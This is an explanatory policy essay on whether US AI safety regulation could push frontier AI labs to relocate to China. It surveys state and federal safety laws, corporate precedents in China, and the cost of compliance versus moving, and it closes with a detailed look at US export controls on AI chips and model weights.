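# Whether safety regulation could push US frontier AI labs to China

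## The claim and the rules it is about

When US legislators consider AI safety regulation, critics often warn that strict rules would send the development of the most advanced AI to China. The warning concerns the frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Safety regulation here means binding rules to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as help in making a biological weapon or a cyberattack on a power grid.

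People mean two things by the warning. The first is relocation, in which an American lab would move its chips, models, staff, money and legal identity to China and continue its frontier work there. The second is ceding ground, in which American labs would stay where they are, but Chinese competitors would close the capability gap, win customers from them or put AI to wider practical use.

Evidence against the claim that labs would relocate to China may not weaken the claim that regulation cedes ground to Chinese rivals. Suppose American law kept a lab's chips from leaving the country. The lab could not relocate, but a rule that delayed its models by six months would still give its Chinese rivals that time. Similarly, a finding that safety rules burden labs very little would weaken the claim that the rules cede ground, but it would not settle whether a lab that wanted to relocate for some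 other reason could do so.

On the American side, the companies that matter most here are:

- OpenAI, in San Francisco, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it;
- Anthropic, also in San Francisco, which makes the Claude models;
- Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini and has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google;
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, which built the Llama models.

The main Chinese developers are:

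- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund and became known worldwide in January 2025 with its R1 model;
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, which develops the Qwen models;
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, which makes Kimi;
- Z.ai, also in Beijing and formerly called Zhipu, which makes the GLM models.

All four Chinese developers have released open-weight models, which means anyone can download and run the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A customer worried about security can keep such a model on its own machines, and Fortune (2026) reported that this makes the cheaper Chinese systems even more attractive. An American business can therefore switch to a Chinese model without any lab moving.

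### Safety rules, from light to heavy

In this debate, "regulation" can mean anything from a duty to publish a document to a ban on further development. The warning that it could push labs to China may be reasonable about a ban even if it is far-fetched about a duty to publish.

The lightest rules require labs to disclose how they handle risk. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that take in more than $500 million a year. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, they must publish a safety framework, release transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

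SB 53 became milder on its way through the legislature. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also let developers send summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models to the emergency office confidentially, instead of publishing them. Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

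New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same pattern and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (2026) reported in *New York RAISE Act* that the state had opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million.

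Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), described it as the first state law with such a requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bill in May 2026. According to Axios, in *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026), the labs still preferred a single federal standard but backed the bill because state laws were becoming more alike, and matching rules in several large states would come close to a federal standard.

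In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that seeks to discourage state AI regulation and directs his advisers to work with Congress on a federal framework that would override it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). SB 53 nevertheless remains in force, and the starting dates of the New York and Illinois laws have not changed.

The federal scheme began as a voluntary one under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. PBS reported that he had called off an earlier signing because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the US lead over China. The law firm Taft describes the procedure in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Agencies develop classified tests of a model's cyberattack and defence capabilities, and set the level at which it counts as a "covered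 frontier model". A developer may then ask whether its model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The arrangement has since become firmer. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 29 September the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord on frontier model safety with Trump, who had dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier that month. In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Force has now given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety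 auditors. The article describes approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach, regardless of the June order's formal terms.

Three proposals in Congress would put federal power over releases into statute. None was law on 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they demand:

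- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original on 23 July, as the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* records. Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's revised version.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, is a licensing regime. A developer would need approval before it released an advanced model.
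- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its prospects are uncertain. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills in September, but Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027.

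The strictest measure is a pause in the development of advanced AI. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (Irwin, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, 2026). Sanders has since called for a pause, which his critics say would weaken the United States against China. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, doubts that the government has a legal mechanism to impose one (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026).

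Companies can also stop by choice. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Amodei takes the risk of ceding ground to China seriously. He would accept a verifiable pause if it included China, which he thinks is unlikely. Failing that, he wants democracies to pace development under strong regulation, while chip controls and better lab security slow China enough that democracies don't cede too much ground.

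### The fight over SB 1047

The claim took much of its present shape in California in 2024, in the debate over a bill considerably heavier than SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, that February. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, describes the version that both houses passed. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and crossed a computing threshold adapted from President Biden's executive order on AI. Their developers would have had to:

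- take reasonable care not to cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or an attack on critical infrastructure;
- publish a safety and security protocol, with redactions, and review it every year;
- assess each model for such dangers before using or releasing it;
- keep the ability to shut down completely any model under their control;
- hire an outside auditor annually and send the attorney general a statement of compliance.

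The attorney general could have sued for damages, sought court orders and, in limited circumstances, obtained civil penalties.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did venture capital firms, trade associations and several of California's Democrats in Congress. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them and then gave measured support. Much of the opposition had nothing to do with geography. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that the computer scientist Andrew Ng and others objected that the bill regulated models instead of harmful uses and was too vague for developers to know when they had complied. Meta argued that companies would stop releasing open models if they were held responsible for whatever others did with them. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford feared that nobody would build on a model that its maker might have to switch off. Representative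 Zoe Lofgren thought the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support legal duties.

Wiener replied that the bill was "light touch" and spared small companies, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called it a bare minimum.

Critics predicted economic losses on the basis of these objections. A report by the news organisation CalMatters, carried by Local News Matters, quoted several letters to legislators. Google expected California to become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. More than 130 start-up founders warned in a letter circulated by the start-up investor Y Combinator that the bill's wording could "kill California tech".

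In OpenAI's letter of 21 August 2024, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote that the bill would slow innovation and "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". OpenAI (2024) also cited Lofgren's fear that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California". Kwon mentioned China only as a competitor over which a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage. An engineer who moved from San Francisco to Austin would escape a Californian law but not the federal rules OpenAI wanted, so the company was arguing about which government should regulate, not that regulation itself drives labs abroad.

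The most detailed forecast of an exodus came from a consultancy, and the California Chamber of Commerce, which led the coalition against the bill, promoted it in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*. In *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), Encina Advisors concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI industries would close or leave the state. The support for this is thin. Most of the document describes how much California had to lose: 32 of the 50 most promising private AI companies, for example, and $27.4 billion in start-up funding for the Bay Area in 2023. For the claim that the bill would create uncertainty for start-ups, it relies on a question-and-answer piece by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning against the bill. It contains no estimate of how many companies would go or what compliance would cost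 them. (It also gives the rise in the state's capital gains tax revenue from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32%, when the correct figure is about 132%.)

Encina Advisors expected departing companies to find other American states attractive, because those states already had clusters of AI firms and moving overseas would cost more.

Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the talk of companies leaving a "tired argument", because the bill would apply to any company serving Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. He also said that technology companies had predicted everyone would leave when California passed its privacy law in 2018, and that this did not happen. A privacy law burdens an AI developer much less than a duty to assess models for catastrophic harm, so the precedent shows that such predictions can be wrong but is weaker evidence that this one was.

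China came up in the debate mostly in connection with open models. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, open models from overseas, probably China, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the top six open models in a ranking he had helped devise were already Chinese. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of the industry. Chinese developers took the lead in open-weight models anyway. This does not refute Stoica's forecast, which was conditional, but something other than SB 1047 must explain the Chinese lead.

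When Wiener returned with SB 53 in 2025, he kept the transparency duties and left out the audits, as Broadband Breakfast noted in *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. By then OpenAI's argument had also changed, to a worry about ceding ground. In a letter to Newsom that August, OpenAI (2025) warned that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation, and compared it to tangling up the aerospace industry during the Space Race.

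### Has anyone predicted a move to China?

National politicians have also mostly warned of losing ground to China, which could happen without any American lab moving there. Senator Ted Cruz told Fox News in 2023 that he feared overly stringent rules would stifle American innovation and let China "take the lead". A 2025 document from the Senate Commerce Committee said the United States risked "ceding its dominance in the global AI race to China" unless Congress acted against conflicting state laws. Others describe domestic regulation as unilateral disarmament, an argument that also doesn't depend on labs relocating. Lawfare disputes this view but grants that heavy-handed rules can make a fast-moving field rigid and entrench incumbents.

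Nobody prominent appears to have explicitly predicted that an American frontier lab would move to China. The technology investor Elad Gil came closest in a September 2023 blog post, where he wrote that "regulating AI will only send it overseas" and disperse cutting-edge work beyond American jurisdiction. He did not name China, and "overseas" could equally mean London or Abu Dhabi. Lazzaro (2023), who quotes the post in *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to 'stifle innovation'*, adds that investors like Gil stood to gain from light regulation.

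Writers on AI safety have asked the question more directly than opponents of regulation have. The forum post *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* lists whether a US lab could "effectively move to China" to escape regulation as one of the questions on which the case for regulation depends. The post leaves the answer open, and uses "China" there as shorthand for any foreign country, including Canada.

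*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, considers moves to any foreign country. It says companies might plausibly want to leave because of restrictive federal rules or a clash with the government like Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but argues that the executive branch could and probably would stop them. It adds that AI companies have already tried to use the threat of relocation to bargain against regulation. Such a threat can influence legislators even if no company intends to carry it out, provided the legislators believe a company could.

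## What it would mean for a lab to move to China

Whether a lab could carry out a threat to move to China depends first on what counts as moving. Redwood Research considers a company that moves abroad to escape US government control. Such a company could not keep renting computers from American cloud providers, because the US government could enforce its restrictions through them. It also could not remain an American corporation, because American corporations must obey US law even if all their researchers work in Beijing.

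By this standard, a lab has relocated to China when it does its frontier work there and no longer relies on the United States for any of the following:

- Chips. The lab needs enough of them to train and run its best models. Redwood Research thinks a frontier company would have to move millions, although it could also try to buy new ones at its destination.
- Model weights and know-how. These include the trained models, the code and data behind them, and whatever the researchers have learned about training. Redwood Research doubts that the part people carry in their heads would be enough to compete with the labs left behind.
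- Staff. The people who do the frontier work have to agree to go.
- Money. Salaries, electricity and new chips have to come from investors and bank accounts that Washington cannot cut off.
- Legal identity. The place of incorporation and the ultimate owner decide whose courts and regulators can give the company orders.

Many steps that companies take abroad fall short of moving a lab. Reincorporating abroad changes which company law applies but does not move the computers or the researchers. A research office employs people in another country while the parent company keeps the main models and the budget. Even a lab headquartered abroad, such as Google DeepMind in London, remains under American control if its owner is American.

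A licensing or resale deal lets foreign customers use a model while its developer stays in its home country. For example, OpenAI does not serve China, but Chinese businesses can use its models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to *Microsoft retreats in China but AI boom helps it keep a window open*, a Reuters story carried by The Standard in August 2026. A company can also take on a local partner to supply what it cannot offer in a foreign market itself.

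### Microsoft, Tesla and Apple in China

Three large American companies do AI work in China or have adapted AI products for it, and their experience gives some idea of which parts of a company's AI work move there and which do not.

Microsoft has gone furthest with research. It opened a lab in Beijing in 1998, and Microsoft Research Asia's *About us* page still lists an address there, along with sites in Shanghai, Hong Kong, Tokyo, Singapore and Vancouver. Former staff include senior leaders at DeepSeek and at SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, so some of the people and know-how Microsoft placed in China ended up with Chinese competitors. Microsoft's money and legal identity stayed American, and the lab did not take over the company's most sensitive work. Its president, Brad Smith, told US lawmakers in 2023 that Microsoft does no research on quantum computing and other sensitive technologies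 in China.

In recent years Microsoft has been moving people out of China. The Standard reports that US export controls limited what its engineers there could work with, and that the company considered closing the lab before deciding to relocate some of its top researchers. Microsoft's labs in Vancouver, Singapore and Tokyo all opened after the United States began restricting AI exports. The Next Web's *Microsoft cuts hundreds of Azure jobs in China as the borderless cloud splinters* reports that in June 2026 Microsoft told between 200 and 400 Azure employees in Beijing and Shanghai that their jobs would end, and offered some of them a move to Canada.

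Microsoft also had trouble transferring its staff. In 2024 it offered 1,000 of its top engineers in China a move to the United States or one of three other Western countries, and only about a third accepted. Many senior engineers instead went to Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do advanced research and stay near their families. An American lab moving to China would also have trouble persuading its staff to go. More or less than a third might accept, but if most of its researchers left rather than move, it would not be the same lab in China.

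Tesla has put data storage and some computing power in Shanghai for its driver-assistance software, which it calls Full Self-Driving, because Chinese and US rules conflict. According to Fortune (2025), Elon Musk said that China would not let Tesla send training video out of the country, while the US government would not let it train in China. Tesla instead used videos of Chinese streets that it found on the internet.

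By February 2026 Tesla had an AI training centre running in Shanghai's Lingang district. It is unclear what had changed on the American side. Grace Tao, a vice president at the company, said the centre had enough computing power to develop assisted-driving features, but Electrek noted that she did not disclose its capacity or cost. TechNode reported that Tesla also keeps its Chinese data in China and is working with Baidu, a Chinese internet company, on high-definition maps.

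In August, Tesla denied rumours that it had emptied the Shanghai data centre and withdrawn the team. It said it was hiring faster, and it reported the rumours to the police. Electrek's *Tesla denies rumors it's abandoning 'Full Self-Driving' push in China* (2026) notes that China was still not on Tesla's list of 12 markets where customers can subscribe to the software, and gives as the most likely reason that Beijing has not approved a wide release. Tesla has therefore moved some chips, some staff and the work of adapting one product. It remains an American company, and its very large Cortex data centre is in Texas.

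Apple has moved the least. It needs Chinese models because ChatGPT, which it uses alongside its own technology in the United States, is not available in China, and neither is Claude. Alibaba's Qwen will answer some Siri requests and help with writing and image recognition. Apple has also trained a separate language model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Apple trains its own AI model for China market*. China's internet regulator registered Apple's service in July 2026, which would make Apple the first foreign company with approval to offer its own AI model there. When the story appeared, it was not clear how Apple would use its own model alongside Qwen and Baidu's technology.

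Apple opened the Qwen features to developers for testing on 4 November and planned a wider release in December, according to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026). MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) still gave a December date on 2 December. The update leaves out the more advanced Siri that Apple unveiled this year. Apple has therefore taken to China a product and a model made for that market, but there is no report that it moved its research staff, its main models or its legal home there.

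None of these companies went to China to escape American regulation. Tesla and Apple took on more regulation to reach Chinese customers. Tesla built local storage and computing to comply with Chinese data law, and Apple waited more than two years after first announcing its AI features. Large companies will evidently accept a lot of regulatory trouble to sell in a market they value.

### What the relocation argument assumes

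For safety rules to drive a frontier lab to China, five things would all have to be true:

1. The rules cost the lab more than moving would.
2. Moving frees the lab from the rules.
3. Washington lets the lab go.
4. China admits the lab on lighter terms than it faces at home.
5. China is a better destination than Britain, the Gulf states or Singapore.

Export controls, investment law and emergency powers affect whether the US government would let a lab leave, and Chinese law sets the terms on which it could enter China. The other premises mostly concern whether the move would make business sense even if both governments allowed it.

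### Would moving free a lab from the rules?

PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* covers Senator Wiener's reply to OpenAI that SB 1047 would apply to any company doing business in California. A developer that moved to Texas would therefore still have the same duties under the law for as long as it sold to Californians.

SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds apply regardless of where a developer has its headquarters. If Congress wrote a federal law the same way, a lab in Shanghai with American customers would need the same safety framework as a lab in San Francisco, and could avoid that requirement only by giving up those customers.

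Legislators can also make purely formal moves less useful. The March 2024 version of SB 1047, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), would have required courts to look past a developer's corporate structure if the developer had arranged it to avoid liability unreasonably, or if the structure would stop the state from collecting penalties. A lab could not have relied on a foreign shell company under that provision. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut the work down in an emergency. A lab that moved its headquarters abroad but kept renting American computers would therefore still have been affected by the law through its supplier.

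This reply to the relocation argument works for rules about selling or deploying a model, but a rule about training may apply only to training in the United States. A national pause on development could be such a rule. It would then not cover a lab that trained in China, unless Congress also barred the resulting models from the American market.

Enforcement is the other difficulty. If a developer has no staff, bank account or property in the United States, a court has little to seize, and Americans can download an open-weight model from anywhere. But a lab that gives its weights away earns nothing from the downloads, and OpenAI and Anthropic depend on paying customers. To bill American companies at scale, they would need contracts and bank transfers that American authorities can reach.

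### Would the rules cost more than moving?

Escaping the rules means losing American customers, so a lab would have to weigh the cost of complying against the value of those customers. To illustrate the scale with round numbers, suppose a lab takes in $40 billion a year, half of it from the United States, and spends $20 billion a year on training. Suppose also that safety rules cost it 1% of its training spending, though the actual share would depend on how much testing and delay the rules involve.

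The lab would then pay $200 million a year to comply. If it left the American market, it would lose $20 billion a year in sales but save the cost of running the models for those customers. If running costs are half of sales, the lab would lose $10 billion a year to save $200 million, or $50 for every dollar saved. Leaving would break even only if compliance cost half of the training budget.

The result does not depend much on the American share. If only a tenth of the lab's sales were at stake, as might be true of a single state's law, the lab would still lose $2 billion a year after running costs, ten times what it saved. These figures leave out the expense of the move itself. Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply most of the data centres that frontier companies use. Redwood Research says almost all of their AI data centres are in the United States, although it found no good estimate of where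 each lab's computing power is. A departing lab would have to replace that capacity while its competitors kept training.

The 1% may overstate the burden of lighter rules, because labs already do some of the work. Wiener said that SB 1047 required large labs to carry out tests they had already committed to. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a co-sponsor of the bill, made a similar point about Google and Meta in a CalMatters guest commentary, *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point*. Both men were campaigning for the bill, but their argument is reasonable, since a law adds little cost where it only requires what a company already does. However, the law also takes away the company's freedom to stop, which could become expensive if a competitor cut corners.

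Stricter rules could cost the hypothetical lab more. Under the March 2024 version of SB 1047, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model with $5 billion in such costs, the maximum fines would be $500 million and $1.5 billion. Fines of this size would hurt the lab, but they are well below the $10 billion a year it would lose by leaving.

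The same version also barred developers from starting training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and it would have let a court order a developer to delete a model. A percentage of training spend does not include costs like these. A lab that cannot legally train its next model could lose customers at home and abroad. In the example, moving might let it keep the $20 billion it earns outside the United States. So while disclosure and audit rules cost far less than moving, a long pause that applied only to American labs might cost more.

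No frontier lab is publicly known to have moved frontier work abroad in the nearly one year since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A full relocation would be hard to miss, since it would involve moving hundreds or thousands of staff, and Redwood Research expects that it would dominate the news for weeks. A gradual shift of hiring or data centres to other countries would be harder to spot. It would also be harder to attribute to regulation, because labs also expand abroad to be near customers and electricity. SB 53's maximum penalty is only $1 million, which is unlikely to make a company with billions in revenue leave, so the absence of departures is weak evidence of how labs would respond to licensing.

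### Why China rather than somewhere else?

A lab that only wanted lighter rules could consider places other than China. Britain already has a large pool of frontier researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind. The Gulf states have capital and energy, and Redwood Research mentions that Saudi Arabia may build more data centres. When American restrictions made research in China harder, Microsoft sent people to Singapore, Tokyo and Vancouver, even though it had run a lab in Beijing for more than two decades.

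China is also a poor market for an American software company. Microsoft has worked on its relations with the Chinese government since the early 1990s, but in 2024 it said China brought in 1.5% of its global revenue. Beijing steers public bodies towards domestic software, and five of the six government guides to buying computer systems that Reuters reviewed did not recommend Microsoft. A lab that became legally Chinese might get better treatment, but it would compete with models such as Kimi, which The Standard describes as far cheaper than Western models and increasingly competitive with them. It would also have to persuade its existing customers in Europe and Asia to send their data to a company under Chinese jurisdiction.

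China has some advantages. It has many good engineers, which is one reason Microsoft decided to stay there. Beijing would also refuse demands from Washington that a US ally such as Britain or Singapore might accept. Redwood Research expects the US government to block moves to allied countries as well, perhaps by prosecuting a company's leaders or cutting it off from some American services. The essay cites Washington's threats against allies to make them enforce chip restrictions on China, and its use of sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy. China's protection could matter to a company in a bitter dispute with the US government, if it cared more about escaping Washington's reach than about keeping its customers. A lab that objected only to the cost of safety rules would have little use for that protection.

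## US export controls on chips, model weights and know-how

A lab that wanted to move to China would have to get its chips, model weights and know-how out of the United States. All of these come under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Under the current rules, BIS would almost certainly refuse to let a frontier lab ship its best chips to China. BIS does not currently enforce any general licence requirement for model weights, but Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company within hours, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

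### What counts as an export

Before a company sends something abroad, it has to work out whether the regulations cover the item, whether its plan counts as an export, whether that export needs a licence and how BIS will judge the application.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists everything physically in the United States, and all items of US origin wherever they are, as subject to the regulations. A chip made in Taiwan is therefore covered while it is in a data centre in Texas. The regulations also cover some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology.

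An export is any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, "in any manner", even if the item is not sold and does not change owner. An introductory section of the regulations, hosted by LegalFix, lists as an example the return of a foreign machine after repair in an American workshop. A lab that shipped its own servers to its own building in Shanghai would also be exporting them.

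Routing the servers through another country would not avoid the controls. If they only passed through Singapore, the regulations would treat the shipment as an export to China. If the lab ran them in Singapore for a year and then sent them to China, the second shipment would be a "reexport", which the regulations also control.

Sharing technology or source code can count as an export even if nothing crosses a border. Under the regulations, a "release" happens when a foreign person learns the technology by inspecting an item or through a spoken or written exchange. A release to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in San Francisco who explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague has therefore exported it to China. The same conversation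 at Google DeepMind in London would be a deemed reexport. Giving someone a password also counts if the giver knows that it will lead to an unauthorised release.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that "foreign person" includes companies incorporated outside the United States as well as people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents. Under that definition, a lab that reincorporated in China would become a foreign person. Its American staff could then need a licence to give the lab controlled technology they had developed themselves.

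An item can come under the regulations without needing a licence. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive items, with the reasons for controlling each. Everything else is classed as EAR99 and needs a licence only if another rule requires one, for example because of who will use the item or how.

BIS can also require a licence from one company without changing the list, by sending it an "is-informed" letter that names the exports covered. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that come before an ordinary rule (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular Chinese buyers. Nvidia received some as recently as 2025, according to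 the law firm HSF Kramer.

The letters also need less agreement within the government than licences do. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that he did not need formal sign-off for the letters from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Commerce could therefore respond quickly to a lab preparing to leave, even if no existing rule mentioned what the lab planned to send.

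### Which AI chips can go to China

All advanced AI chips need a licence for China. Since 15 January 2026, however, BIS has been willing to consider applications for some of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. In technical terms, a chip qualifies if its total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power, is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS used to presume that it would refuse such applications, but now decides case by case if the exporter certifies, among other things, that:

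- American customers have enough supply, and the exports will not delay their orders or take factory capacity away from them;
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received;
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before they leave;
- the recipient will screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote use.

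BIS still presumes that it will refuse everything else, including a qualifying chip that takes a different route to China.

| Controlled AI chips | How BIS treats the application |
|---|---|
| H200 class or weaker, from the United States to users in China | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions |
| H200 class or weaker, to China from a third country | Presumption of denial |
| Anything stronger, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, to China | Presumption of denial |
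| Any of these, to a company with Chinese headquarters in another country | Presumption of denial |

The licence requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters dates from November 2023. Exporters had asked whether it still applied, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May that it did. If a lab moved its headquarters to Beijing but kept its data centres in Malaysia, it would need a licence for every new advanced chip it sent there, and BIS would review each application with a presumption of denial. The guidance does not, "until further notice", require legitimate data centre operators to stop using or servicing chips already in use.

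Commerce has approved many sales under the looser policy. Companies sought to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, about 26%, according to *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), a November 2026 announcement by the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The figures cover December 2025 to May 2026, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military.

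Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments. Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

Congress is now close to tightening the rules. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on a move to add the act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves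 to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting, says Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed and that they might release the text within days.

The Act was not yet law on 4 December, and the defence bill does not guarantee its passage. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from that year's defence bill. The prospects look better this time. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass at up to 65%.

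The Act would change less for a lab thinking of moving than for Nvidia, because BIS already applies a presumption of denial to Blackwell exports to China. But Commerce can reverse its own policy at any time, as it did for the H200, and it could not reverse a statute. The Act's final wording would determine whether a bar on sales also covers a lab that ships chips it already owns.

### Why these sales do not let an American lab move its data centres

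Tencent's approval for 150,000 American chips gives OpenAI no right to export anything to China, including its own chips, because each licence covers a particular exporter, product and recipient. OpenAI would have to apply for its own licence, and it would face several problems.

Chips are the most obvious obstacle to moving a lab to China. Frontier labs want the most powerful hardware available, and BIS presumptively denies export licenses for anything more powerful than the H200 class. A lab could move only its older chips, but it would then be trying to compete at the frontier with hardware that its rivals were replacing.

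The permitted export volumes are also too small for a lab to move. Redwood Research estimates that a move would take millions of chips. Two million H200s, for example, would be more than twice the number BIS approved for all Chinese buyers together in six months. Under the 50% limit, BIS could approve that many case by case only after American customers had received at least four million H200s, and every H200 already sent to Chinese buyers would count against the same limit.

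The application form was also clearly written for chipmakers. Applicants must provide the number of units shipped to American customers and evidence that production for China won't divert factory capacity. Nvidia has this information about its own products, but a lab that had bought the chips would need Nvidia's help to certify it.

BIS could still refuse a lab that met every condition. The stated purpose of the January rule's conditions is to ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities do not exceed America's. An official can argue that selling Tencent an older chip keeps China dependent on American technology while the best hardware stays at home. The same official would probably struggle to justify letting a leading American lab move its data centres to Shanghai.

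A frontier lab that moved to China could not rely on smuggling to get its chips there either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. But smugglers can use small shipments and shell companies, whereas a frontier lab would have to move whole data centres without its suppliers, landlords or employees noticing.

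A lab in China could instead leave the chips where they are and use them over the internet, as Chinese AI companies already do with data centres in other countries. Export law has traditionally not treated remote use as an export. The AI Overwatch Act includes language against the practice. The separate Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS control foreign access to American technology through a network. In any case, a lab that depended on American-controlled data centres would still be within the US government's reach.

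### The 2025 control on model weights

Model weights are much easier to move than chips because they are files. The Biden administration put them on the control list in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, which also required licences to export advanced AI chips worldwide. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation".

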